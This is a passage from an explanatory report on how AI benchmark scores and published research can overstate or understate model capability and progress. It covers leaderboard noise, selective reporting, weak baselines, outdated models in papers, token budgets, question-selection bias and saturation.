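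The part of a model's score that is due to luck shrinks gradually as new votes come in. In its 2025 reply, LMArena proposed waiting for 2,000 new votes when a provider had tested more than ten models at once. If a model already had 3,000 votes and all of them still count, three fifths of the lucky part would remain after those 2,000 votes, so an initial 13 points would shrink to about 8. After 10,000 new votes, 3 points would remain. An analyst can avoid most of this error by waiting a few months before adding a new model to a chart.

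### Who reports a score

Model announcements provide less data to audit than Arena battles, so auditors have to work from published scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

For 98% of scores, readers have no second measurement to check the reported one against. The single report often comes from an outside tester rather than the developer. Third parties produced 186 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example. Reports by the developer alone were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

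When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). They also report a much lower rate, 7.2%, among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, probably because most of those pairs had no two scores on the same metric and so could not count as disagreements. If so, the 51.9% rate better reflects how often comparable reports conflict.

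Some of these conflicts may be errors in the database. The software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark was right for 98.3% of models in a sample but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so it may sometimes compare scores from two different tests. One listed conflict is between scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and they may have tested different ones. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling noise, which can exceed it on a short test. And people may be more likely to publish a second measurement when they doubt the first, so the rate of disagreement among the other 98.2% could be lower.

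### Why two honest scores can differ

Scores can also conflict because of differences in elicitation, such as the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model solves half the questions on a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It averages 50% with one attempt per question. If the tester allows four attempts and counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds, it averages 67%.

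Tools can also affect scores, since a model that can run code makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than one that has to work everything out in text. The test harness, the software that presents the questions and marks the answers, affects scores too. Harnesses may differ in whether they accept "0.5" as well as "1/2", and in how long an answer can be before they cut it off.

Reuel and colleagues document a large gap between two published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500. The website LLM Stats lists 84.7%, while the testing company Artificial Analysis reports 98.9%. The difference is 71 of the 500 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Reuel and colleagues think the test set-up is the likely cause, but readers can't tell which setting was responsible because 95% of the published GPT-5 results omit either the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.

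In log-odds, the two scores are 1.7 and 4.5, a difference as large as a rise from 50% to 94%. A trend that mixed the two set-ups could therefore show a large gain, or a decline, between equally good models.

Across the whole database, 96.5% of results lack at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues could compare developers' reports with outsiders' reports for 180 pairs. The outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

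A leaderboard can limit the damage from selective reporting by listing each set-up as a separate entry. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that Arena added Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels in July 2026, and added GPT-5.6 Sol to the coding leaderboard both with and without a particular harness. Arena also revises old scores. In the same month it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's ratings using only votes cast since July 1, and in October it changed how it scores the reliability of agents' commands, which moved many models. Anyone who builds a trend from saved copies of a leaderboard should therefore check whether the scoring rules stayed the same.

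### Choosing which benchmarks to announce

Developers also choose which results to announce, and the survey of recent releases described earlier included 26 coding benchmarks they could choose from. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good, so that each benchmark is a coin toss. The new model would lead on about 13 of the 26, and its developer could publish a table with eight wins and no losses. If the eight benchmarks had been chosen in advance, the chance of winning all of them would be only 1 in 256.

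Leaving out results where a model lost to its competitors hardly affects a running maximum. It matters more for an index that combines whatever scores are available for each model, because the missing scores would have lowered the estimate. The omissions can also change the index's slope if independent testers fill the gaps for models from some years but not others.

### How solid a lead is

Many research papers also claim that their method is state of the art because it has the best average over several tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, reports that at major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers make such a claim in the abstract. Oh used public results from ten leaderboards to test how much evidence usually supports a better average.

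For each pair of models, Oh called the one with the better average the winner and computed three numbers:

- **Size:** the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. The winner fails if this is 0.2 or less.
- **Consistency:** the share of tasks on which the winner is ahead. It fails at 60% or less.
- **Stability:** the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase the lead. It fails at 20% or less.

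For example, a model that beats its rival by 5 points on three tasks and loses by 1 point on seven has an average lead of 0.8 points and a size score of 0.28, which passes. But it fails the other two tests, because it wins on only 30% of the tasks and removing two of the three it wins reverses the result.

Oh compared all pairs among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or all available models where there were fewer. The table shows the percentage of pairs that failed each test on seven of the ten:

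| Leaderboard | Tasks | Size | Consistency | Stability | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| TabArena (yes-or-no predictions from tables) | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM (forecasting, absolute errors) | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
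| TSFM (forecasting, squared errors) | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Across all ten leaderboards, slightly more than half of the pairs failed at least one test. The two language-model leaderboards had lower failure rates, at 39% and 44%. The last two rows use the same models and data, but only one squares the errors. Squaring gives more weight to a few large errors, and this alone raised the failure rate by 13 points.

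Using more tasks did not lower the failure rates much. They stayed about the same when Oh drew as few as seven tasks from the 57 MMLU subjects. The rate was highest among the top ten models, where people care most about the ranking, and fell as Oh included weaker models.

The size test is lenient because, with 57 tasks, a size score of 0.2 is about 1.5 standard errors, which most researchers would not call significant. But the stability test removes the tasks that most favour the winner, a strict worst case that would rarely arise by chance. The count of fragile pairs is also higher because a pair needs to fail only one of the three tests. And a model's better average can be justified even if it loses on most tasks, as long as it is far better on the few that users need.

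Fragile leads matter much less for progress charts than for claims about which model is best. The gap between first and second place was 0.08% of the score on HELM MMLU and no more than 1.9% on any of the ten leaderboards, so the record score is off by very little if the wrong model is in first place. The choice of tasks can have a larger effect, because large gains on a few tasks can raise a new model's average even when there is no progress on most tasks. Oh used a single copy of each leaderboard and did not examine whether leads have become more or less fragile over time.

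### Scores that nobody disclosed

Singh and colleagues could count private variants on the Arena but had no access to their final ratings, so they could not check whether each company released its highest-scoring variant or calculate how many points any company gained by choosing among variants. A company may pick a variant because it is cheaper, faster or safer, in which case its published rating has little or no selection bias. Estimating the slope error would also require knowing whether private testing has been growing, and their count covers only three months, which is too short to show this.

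Researchers could count the variants only because the Arena tests them in public. If a company runs 50 versions of a model on SWE-bench Pro in its own data centre, outsiders can't see those runs. Reuel and colleagues' database can't fill this gap, because it contains only published results.

An analyst without the scores can still calculate how many hidden variants would be needed for luck to explain a claimed lead. A better remedy would be for developers to state before testing which benchmarks and settings they will report, as medical researchers do for trials. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

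## Systematic reviews of published papers

Outsiders cannot see a company's private test runs, but they can read all the published research on a question. In a systematic review, they search for every relevant paper by stated rules, so they can't pick only the examples that suit an argument. They can then check whether the reported successes hold up and whether failures are suspiciously rare.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

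Engineers simulate flowing air and water with partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity change across space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and calculate an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so many researchers have trained neural networks to produce answers faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper comparing the speed of a neural network with that of a standard solver on fluid-related equations. They checked the publications of 258 authors and all papers citing either of two key works, and found 82 that met their criteria by April 2023. In 76 of these, the researchers claimed that their network beat the standard solver. In four the network did worse, and in two the results were similar or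 mixed.

McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 claims by two rules. One is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, the most cited of the 76, reported a time of 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a standard solver. But the standard solver was more accurate and could have run much faster on a coarser grid. Without this rule, a researcher could report that a solver on a coarse grid is hundreds of times faster than the same solver on a fine one.

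The other rule is to compare with an efficient standard method. The best method depends on the equation, and an unsuitable one can be orders of magnitude slower, so choosing well takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule and so used a weak baseline. About 40 ignored differences in accuracy, 25 used an inefficient method, and a few did both. Fourteen made a fair comparison, and these tended to report smaller gains. The remaining two were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim emailed each paper's authors, received 15 replies about 23 papers, and changed six verdicts.

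Neither rule counts the time it takes to produce training data and train the network. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend reporting how many simulations a user must run before the network repays that time. If a standard simulation takes t seconds and the network is s times as fast, the number is

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t(1 − 1/s))

where C_data and C_train are the times for producing the data and for training. With ten hours of preparation, a one-second standard simulation and a tenfold speedup, N is 40,000.

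McGreivy and Hakim also reproduced ten of the 60 unfair comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the network in seven cases. Here are five of the ten:

| Learned method | Original claim | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
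| Learned flow solver, two-dimensional flow | 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

If three in ten of the 60 unfair wins survived a stronger baseline, about 18 would remain. Adding the 14 fair wins gives 32 wins in 82 papers, or 39% instead of the published 93%. This is only a rough guess, because with ten reproductions, sampling error alone would allow a total of anywhere from about 18 to 53 wins, and McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems to reproduce.

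### Signs of missing failures

Such a high success rate suggests that researchers leave failures unpublished or present them as successes. In a wider sample of 232 abstracts that gave experimental results, McGreivy and Hakim found 220 with only positive results, 12 with both positive and negative results, and none with only negative results. But a high success rate is weaker evidence of selective reporting here than in medicine, where a drug either works in a trial or does not, because the inventor of a method can keep improving it until it works. The final success may be real.

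Close reading of the papers gave more direct evidence. In six papers, the researchers reported running times for some equations but not others. In nine, they measured performance in unusual ways that made the method look better or hid a poor result. In three, they used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text. McGreivy and Hakim regard such choices as signs of selective reporting and of outcome switching (changing the main outcome after seeing the results). But without a plan written in advance, nobody can establish what the researchers originally meant to report.

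To find authors who knew that their method was slow, McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that they had left out of the main review because standard solvers are known to be much faster. In each paper, the authors had used a standard solver to check the network's accuracy and so must have noticed the difference in speed. Only five of the 60 abstracts (8%) compared the speeds, against 61 of the 76 abstracts (80%) that claimed a win.

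This contrast partly reflects how the papers were selected, because the 76 had to compare speeds to be included, while the other 60 only had to report accuracy. Seven of the 60 compared speeds anywhere in the text, and five of those seven (71%, not far from 80%) did so in the abstract. Stronger evidence is that 53 of the 60 papers did not mention the method's best-known weakness. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings on reporting bias as evidence, not proof.

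### Recommender systems, search and medical images

Researchers have found weak baselines in many other fields. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues examined 26 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommending products or films. They could reproduce the set-up of only 12, even after asking the authors for missing code. They then tuned a range of older methods, trying 50 settings for each.

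Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, did better than the network in eight of the 12 cases. When they added established linear models, only one network was still clearly ahead, and only on one dataset, a result they call "phantom progress". The test slightly favoured the older methods, because each network had to beat the best of up to 13 of them and one could win by luck, but such luck is unlikely to explain 11 defeats in 12.

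In response, the main conference on recommender systems opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020 and had accepted 51 by 2025. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) finds that this work has made research more transparent but still relies on a narrow set of datasets, algorithms and test procedures.

Evidence from search engines is more directly relevant to trend lines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared results from 109 papers, published from 2005 onwards, that used a document search test first set for a 2004 competition. The results were measured by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. In the 2004 competition, the median entry scored 0.258 and the best scored 0.333.

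In 36 of the 109 papers (33%), the baseline scored below that median. In 65 (60%), even the best result was below what a standard search method achieves with default settings. Only six papers beat the best entry of 2004, and the record, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Yang and colleagues found no upward trend. Some of the papers had other aims, such as speed, but on the whole they are a real example of the pattern described earlier, in which paper after paper reports a gain while the best score to date stays flat.

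Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a well-tuned standard method, and only one improved it significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a later study tested more methods with entirely different software and confirmed that most neural methods of this period could not beat well-tuned keyword search.

The flat line did not predict later progress, though. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, soon improved results on some search tasks, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues acknowledge. Yang and colleagues had come across an early sign of this in a 2019 paper that used a pretrained language model. It had the best neural score on another measure, 0.538 compared with 0.472 for their own best combination, but they had to leave it out of the 109 because it did not report average precision.

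The main problem in medical imaging is small test sets. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining organs or tumours supported the claim with a significance test. The typical lead was 0.01, or one percentage point for accuracy. The median test set in the classification papers had 500 images.

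Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each winning method was no better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 30% in 58% of them. For the outlining papers, the shares were 53% and 25%. These figures do not mean that 86% of the claims were false. The formulas given earlier yield about a one-in-four chance that a new method is no better when it leads by one point on 500 images, with accuracy around 85% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' errors. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting such a lead takes at least eight times as many images. Their estimates account only for chance in which images are in the test, so any selection among methods or settings would make the claims even less reliable.

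General machine-learning papers had similar gaps. In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 papers from a leading 2017 conference, all proposing methods for learning from labelled examples. Of these papers, 55% included a state-of-the-art baseline, 32% reported confidence intervals and 3% made a formal statistical comparison.

Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) gathered 107 critical surveys in *Are We Learning Yet?* and found that well-tuned simple methods matched newer ones in graph learning, clinical prediction, 3D reconstruction and several other fields. Such a collection cannot show how common the problem is, because critics tend to investigate fields they already suspect, and a survey that finds nothing wrong is harder to publish.

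### Papers accepted before the results are known

None of these reviews isolates the effect of publication rules. Psychologists have come closer by studying Registered Reports, a format in which researchers submit their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

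The publication rule probably does not account for the whole gap. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier analysis of much the same material, found that two thirds of the Registered Reports repeated previous studies, while none of the ordinary papers did. Researchers may prefer to repeat findings they doubt. Among Registered Reports of original work, 54% of first hypotheses were supported, still far below 96%, but the 54% comes from only 26 papers.

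Other comparisons show smaller differences. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and counted all their hypotheses, not just the first. On average, 46% of hypotheses were at least partly supported in the Registered Reports, compared with 78% in the ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* describes two further comparisons, with rates of 64% versus 79% and 48% versus 66%, but these also included preregistered studies that had no promise of publication.

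The figures from psychology do not apply directly to AI. Machine-learning researchers can redesign a failing method and try again, whereas psychologists cannot change how memory works, so some of the excess of positive results in machine learning comes from successful engineering. The share of positive results also has no fixed relation to the size of a score. As explained earlier, leaving out weak results does not change a running maximum.

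The gap suggests that rules can greatly change what researchers publish, even when most of them are honest. Machine learning has no comparable experiment because registration has not caught on there. McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to accept Registered Reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports in psychology and neuroscience as more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less novel, despite a common worry that such papers would be dull.

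### Whether to publish methods that failed

A more modest reform would be to publish more negative results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) that research groups waste computing power on ideas that others have already tried and abandoned. They add that reviewers who demand record scores discourage risky ideas and favour rich laboratories. Some failures have also been useful. For example, researchers designed the LSTM after others had documented why earlier networks could not learn from long sequences.

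*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that language models have made records of failed experiments easier to find. In the past, repeating a failed experiment could take less effort than searching for a record of it. The paper also suggests that models trained mostly on reports of success may overestimate the chance that an experiment will work, and proposes testing this on clinical trials with known outcomes.

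The main difficulty is that a failed method may only have been badly tuned. Karl and colleagues reply that successes may also depend on one lucky setting or a convenient dataset, and that both need careful experiments. This reply is only partly convincing, because a success that holds up on new data proves that at least one good setting exists, whereas a claim of failure also covers settings that nobody tried.

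When a method fails, a researcher can reduce doubt about whether other settings would have worked by trying more of them and reporting how many they tried. Suppose 5% of the plausible settings would make a method work. Ten random tries would find at least one of them 40% of the time, and fifty tries would do so 92% of the time. A failure is therefore fairly informative after fifty tries but not after ten. Lee proposes labelling published failures as flawed experiments, sound null results or ambiguous cases. Most failures of lightly tuned methods would be ambiguous.

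Karl and colleagues also suggest reviewing papers in two stages, with the results hidden from reviewers in the first. This would reduce the reviewers' bias, but authors would already know their results and could still leave failures unpublished. As described earlier, authors withholding results was the larger problem in medicine. Machine learning already has workshops for negative results, but Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for such results has seen little activity in recent years.

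The number of attempts may be the most useful part of a published failure for measuring progress, because readers could use it to estimate how much luck contributed to the best score.

### What method papers reveal about frontier models

Most of the papers in these reviews propose a new method and test it on a small or specialized model. The scores on frontier progress charts come mainly from developers and outside testers who run finished models. If a company adopts a technique because of a misleading paper, the technique will not improve its model's score on a sound test, so exaggerated gains in the literature do not by themselves raise frontier scores. Academic papers can also understate progress by testing outdated models and drawing conclusions about current ones.

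Weak baselines matter more for estimates of progress in methods, such as how much less computing power a new training technique needs. Multiplying together the speedups claimed in successive papers could greatly overestimate that progress. It would be better to run old and new methods side by side with equal tuning, as in the optimizer comparison described earlier.

Method papers are often the main evidence for claims that AI is speeding up a particular science. A forecaster who took the 76 fluid papers at face value would conclude that neural networks had already made these simulations tens or hundreds of times faster, but in most of the reproduced cases a good standard solver would have been faster than the neural network.

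## Evidence that published results understate capability

Most of the selection described so far makes AI look stronger than it is, but several common practices make it look weaker. For example, researchers often test models that are no longer the best available.

### Papers about outdated models

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models tested in papers lag behind the best available ones. They started with 112,303 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that matched search terms such as "ChatGPT". They used a language model to read the abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law or programming. For 12,668 of these, they compared the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests, using Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results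 from many benchmarks.

The median gap between the models in papers and the best available models was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, so the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast as the best ones.

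Both figures depend heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, only 18.4% gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a longer delay puts the tests at a time when the best available model was weaker, so the gap shrinks:

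| Assumed delay (days) | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

In the 746 papers that state their test date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. The true delay may usually be closer to a year than to six months, in which case most of the headline figure of 10.45 points comes from the assumed delay. But these papers may also be unusual. Papers with readable full text were more often from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap was 2.21 points for 2024 papers, compared with 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It seems safe to say that the typical paper tests a model some months behind the best, but the headline figure could easily be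 three times too high.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured how old each model was when the medical paper testing it was published, which avoided guessing test dates. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was 21 months for randomized trials and three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. However, developers are also more likely to stop updating a model family during a slow trial, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

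A paper's conclusion can still be true when the model it tested is outdated. If an old model invents legal citations, the newest one may do so too, and only a new test can show whether it does. Gringras and Salahshoor make the same point, and they reran none of the experiments. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, which creates a risk that readers will take a finding about GPT-3.5 as a finding about AI today.

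This bias leads anyone who judges AI by the applied literature to underestimate its capability. Because the gap is growing, they also underestimate the rate of progress. The bias hardly affects charts of record scores.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can also understate a current model by giving it too little computing time or poor tools. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. The table shows how many points the models gained on average beyond the usual budget:

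| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

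Published scores on the first two benchmarks may therefore be far below what the same models can achieve, while scores on the other three are probably close, at least for this kind of extra effort. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

The set-up was also lenient, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was right. In half of the runs, it also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Part of the gain would disappear in ordinary use, because users who don't know the answer can't always pick the right one out of several. The gain would remain on tasks where users can check the result, such as finding a working attack on a computer system.

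Small token budgets distort estimates of the rate of progress as well as estimates of capability. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly modest budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A fixed small budget therefore lowers the newest models' scores the most and makes progress look too slow. Raising the budget over time makes progress look faster, and FrontierMath's usual budget of 1 million tokens is already ten times its original one.

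Better software around a model can also raise its score. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) used 72 runs to test whether a strong model could write supporting software for a weaker one, on tasks such as working out what one person believes about another's beliefs. It reports large and reliable gains, especially for models that had been making correctable errors. If older models make more of these errors, testing every model without such software understates the older models' capability most and makes the trend in scores over time too steep.

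The combined effect of several weaknesses is harder to estimate. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate it with a calculation in which nine changes, such as removing tools, cut a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. But they had direct measurements for only three of the changes, and each of those also involved switching to an older model, so the calculation cannot show how much the settings matter for one model.

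Benchmark scores can understate a model's capability when they count blocked questions as failures. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, the provider's content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts from reaching Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. If a leaderboard counted the blocked attempts as failures, the model's score could not exceed 2.3%. The older Claude Fable 5 answered 393 times, so it could score up to 65.5%, and the leaderboard could show a large drop between the two versions even if the newer one was better. This way of scoring also makes progress look slower if filters become stricter over time. However, a blocked attempt is a failure when the goal is to measure how useful the product is.

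### Models that companies have not released

A chart of public scores also leaves out models that a company is still using or testing privately, and the missing scores may include the highest.

If companies always release models six months after they first work, and capability grows by 12.5 ECI points a year, published results understate current capability by about 6 points. The delay affects the measured slope only if it changes. If it grew from three months to six over two years, published results would show 21 months of progress in 24 months, making the slope 12.5% too shallow. A shrinking delay would make the slope too steep.

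Disclosures occasionally reveal part of this gap. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute two successive versions of a model called Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Such a test shows that a model existed by a certain date, but not how long the company had been using it. One case also cannot show how long the delay typically is, let alone whether delays are growing.

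Participants in a study can also cause its results to understate capability by leaving out the work on which AI helps most. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Such omissions lower the measured speed-up, and they would also make progress look slower if developers held back more work as AI improved.

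### Benchmarks built from failed questions

Benchmark authors often discard the questions that current models answer correctly, since a test that every model passes cannot be used to compare them. But some of a model's failures are bad luck, so it will usually do better on the questions it failed when it tries them again, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose an author writes 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. The current model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question and a 10% chance of answering each hard one. The author runs it once and keeps only the questions it fails, which on average are 50 easy ones and 450 hard ones. The next model is equally good at the easy questions but has a 30% chance on the hard ones. Their average scores would be:

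| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 500 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, run used for selection | 50% | 0% |
| Current model, new run | 50% | 18% |
| Next model | 60% | 36% |

On the kept questions, the score appears to rise from 0% to 36%, but half of that rise would have happened without any improvement. The author can avoid this error by rerunning the current model and publishing 18% as its score. The remaining 18-point rise is real, but it is larger than the 10-point rise on the full set because the selection kept mostly hard questions, where the next model improved.

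Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known benchmark of this kind. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 that several leading models got wrong went to human review. The final version has 2,500. A University of Sydney article (2026) gives the early scores as 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at Humanity's Last Exam* notes that this difficulty was partly by design, because the organizers had used these models to select the questions.

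The early scores are probably above zero because the models had a second try and because about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, which allows lucky guesses. They therefore correspond to the 18% in the example, not the 0%. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8%, and better luck cannot explain a rise of more than 40 points.

A second try does not remove every effect of the selection. The models used to choose the questions may consistently fail some that equally good models can solve, in which case a later model scores higher simply because its weaknesses are different. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much models lose by helping to choose the questions. Li used stored answers to BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, to simulate panels of eight models that kept only the tasks that fewer than half of them solved. On the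 answers used for selection, a panel member scored 4.05 points lower than if an outside model had taken its place on the panel. The loss was only 1.24 points on the same model's answers to differently presented versions of the tasks.

About 70% of the loss was therefore tied to the particular answers used for selection, and the rest also appeared on new answers. Larger panels reduced the loss on the answers used for selection, to 0.39 points with 96 models. Li also examined MMLU-Pro, which excludes original questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Five of those models scored 1.68 points lower than comparable outside models on the original questions that remained, although one of the five scored higher. These effects could change a close ranking but are small compared with the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

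Choosing a benchmark's hardest questions by models' scores can understate those models' capability, because some of their failures were bad luck. Selecting questions with models outside the planned comparison reduces this problem. For part of its test of factual accuracy, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) selected questions with five open-weight models and then evaluated commercial ones. The commercial models may share some weaknesses with the open-weight models, so their scores can still be lower than on ordinary questions, but the selection does not penalize them for their own bad luck. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) instead chose the ten hardest groups of tasks by the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This may put those three models at a disadvantage against later ones, though averaging over 16 tasks in each group left less room for luck.

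Later models can also benefit from shortcuts that remain after questions are filtered. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studied legal multiple-choice questions filtered so that one model could only guess when shown the answer options without the question. Under the same condition, two of eleven other models scored higher than a bias towards certain answer positions could explain. Higher scores on such a test may therefore partly reflect the use of clues in the options rather than knowledge of law.

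Choosing questions that existing models failed makes the early scores too low and the slope too steep. This bias lasts until models that played no part in the selection hold the records at both ends of the trend. The same bias may affect time horizon estimates. A METR researcher writes that METR mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years, and accepts that this could introduce selection bias.

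### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that their results barely differ. A model that halves its error rate from 2% to 1% gains only one point, or five questions on a 500-question test, and a difference that small can easily be noise. Faulty tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified worsen the problem by lowering the highest achievable score. Saturation therefore flattens the trend in scores over time and understates how capable the strongest models are on anything harder than the test.

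Scores near the ceiling can also hide weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests leading models on simple questions arranged in families of four. On a lenient measure, which gives credit for a family if the model succeeds at least once, all 12 models in one comparison scored between 98.5% and 100%. On a strict measure that requires consistent success, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. An analyst who used the lenient scores to measure reliability would overestimate it and could miss years of improvement.

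A plateau in benchmark scores is weak evidence that AI progress has slowed. Many of the record-score curves that Ott and colleagues studied flattened, but some may have done so because scores were already near the benchmark's maximum. METR has the same difficulty with its own task suite, which it describes as nearly saturated.

Benchmark authors usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, which can then overstate progress. In September 2026, Humanity's Last Exam gained a separate, regularly updated version that replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so that researchers can switch when models reach the limit of the original. A chart that joined the two versions without adjustment would understate progress at the switch. If the authors again choose questions that current models fail, scores on the new version may then rise faster than capability. An analyst who follows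 one benchmark at a time could therefore see AI progress seem to speed up or slow down merely because the test is new or old.

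## Corrections borrowed from meta-science

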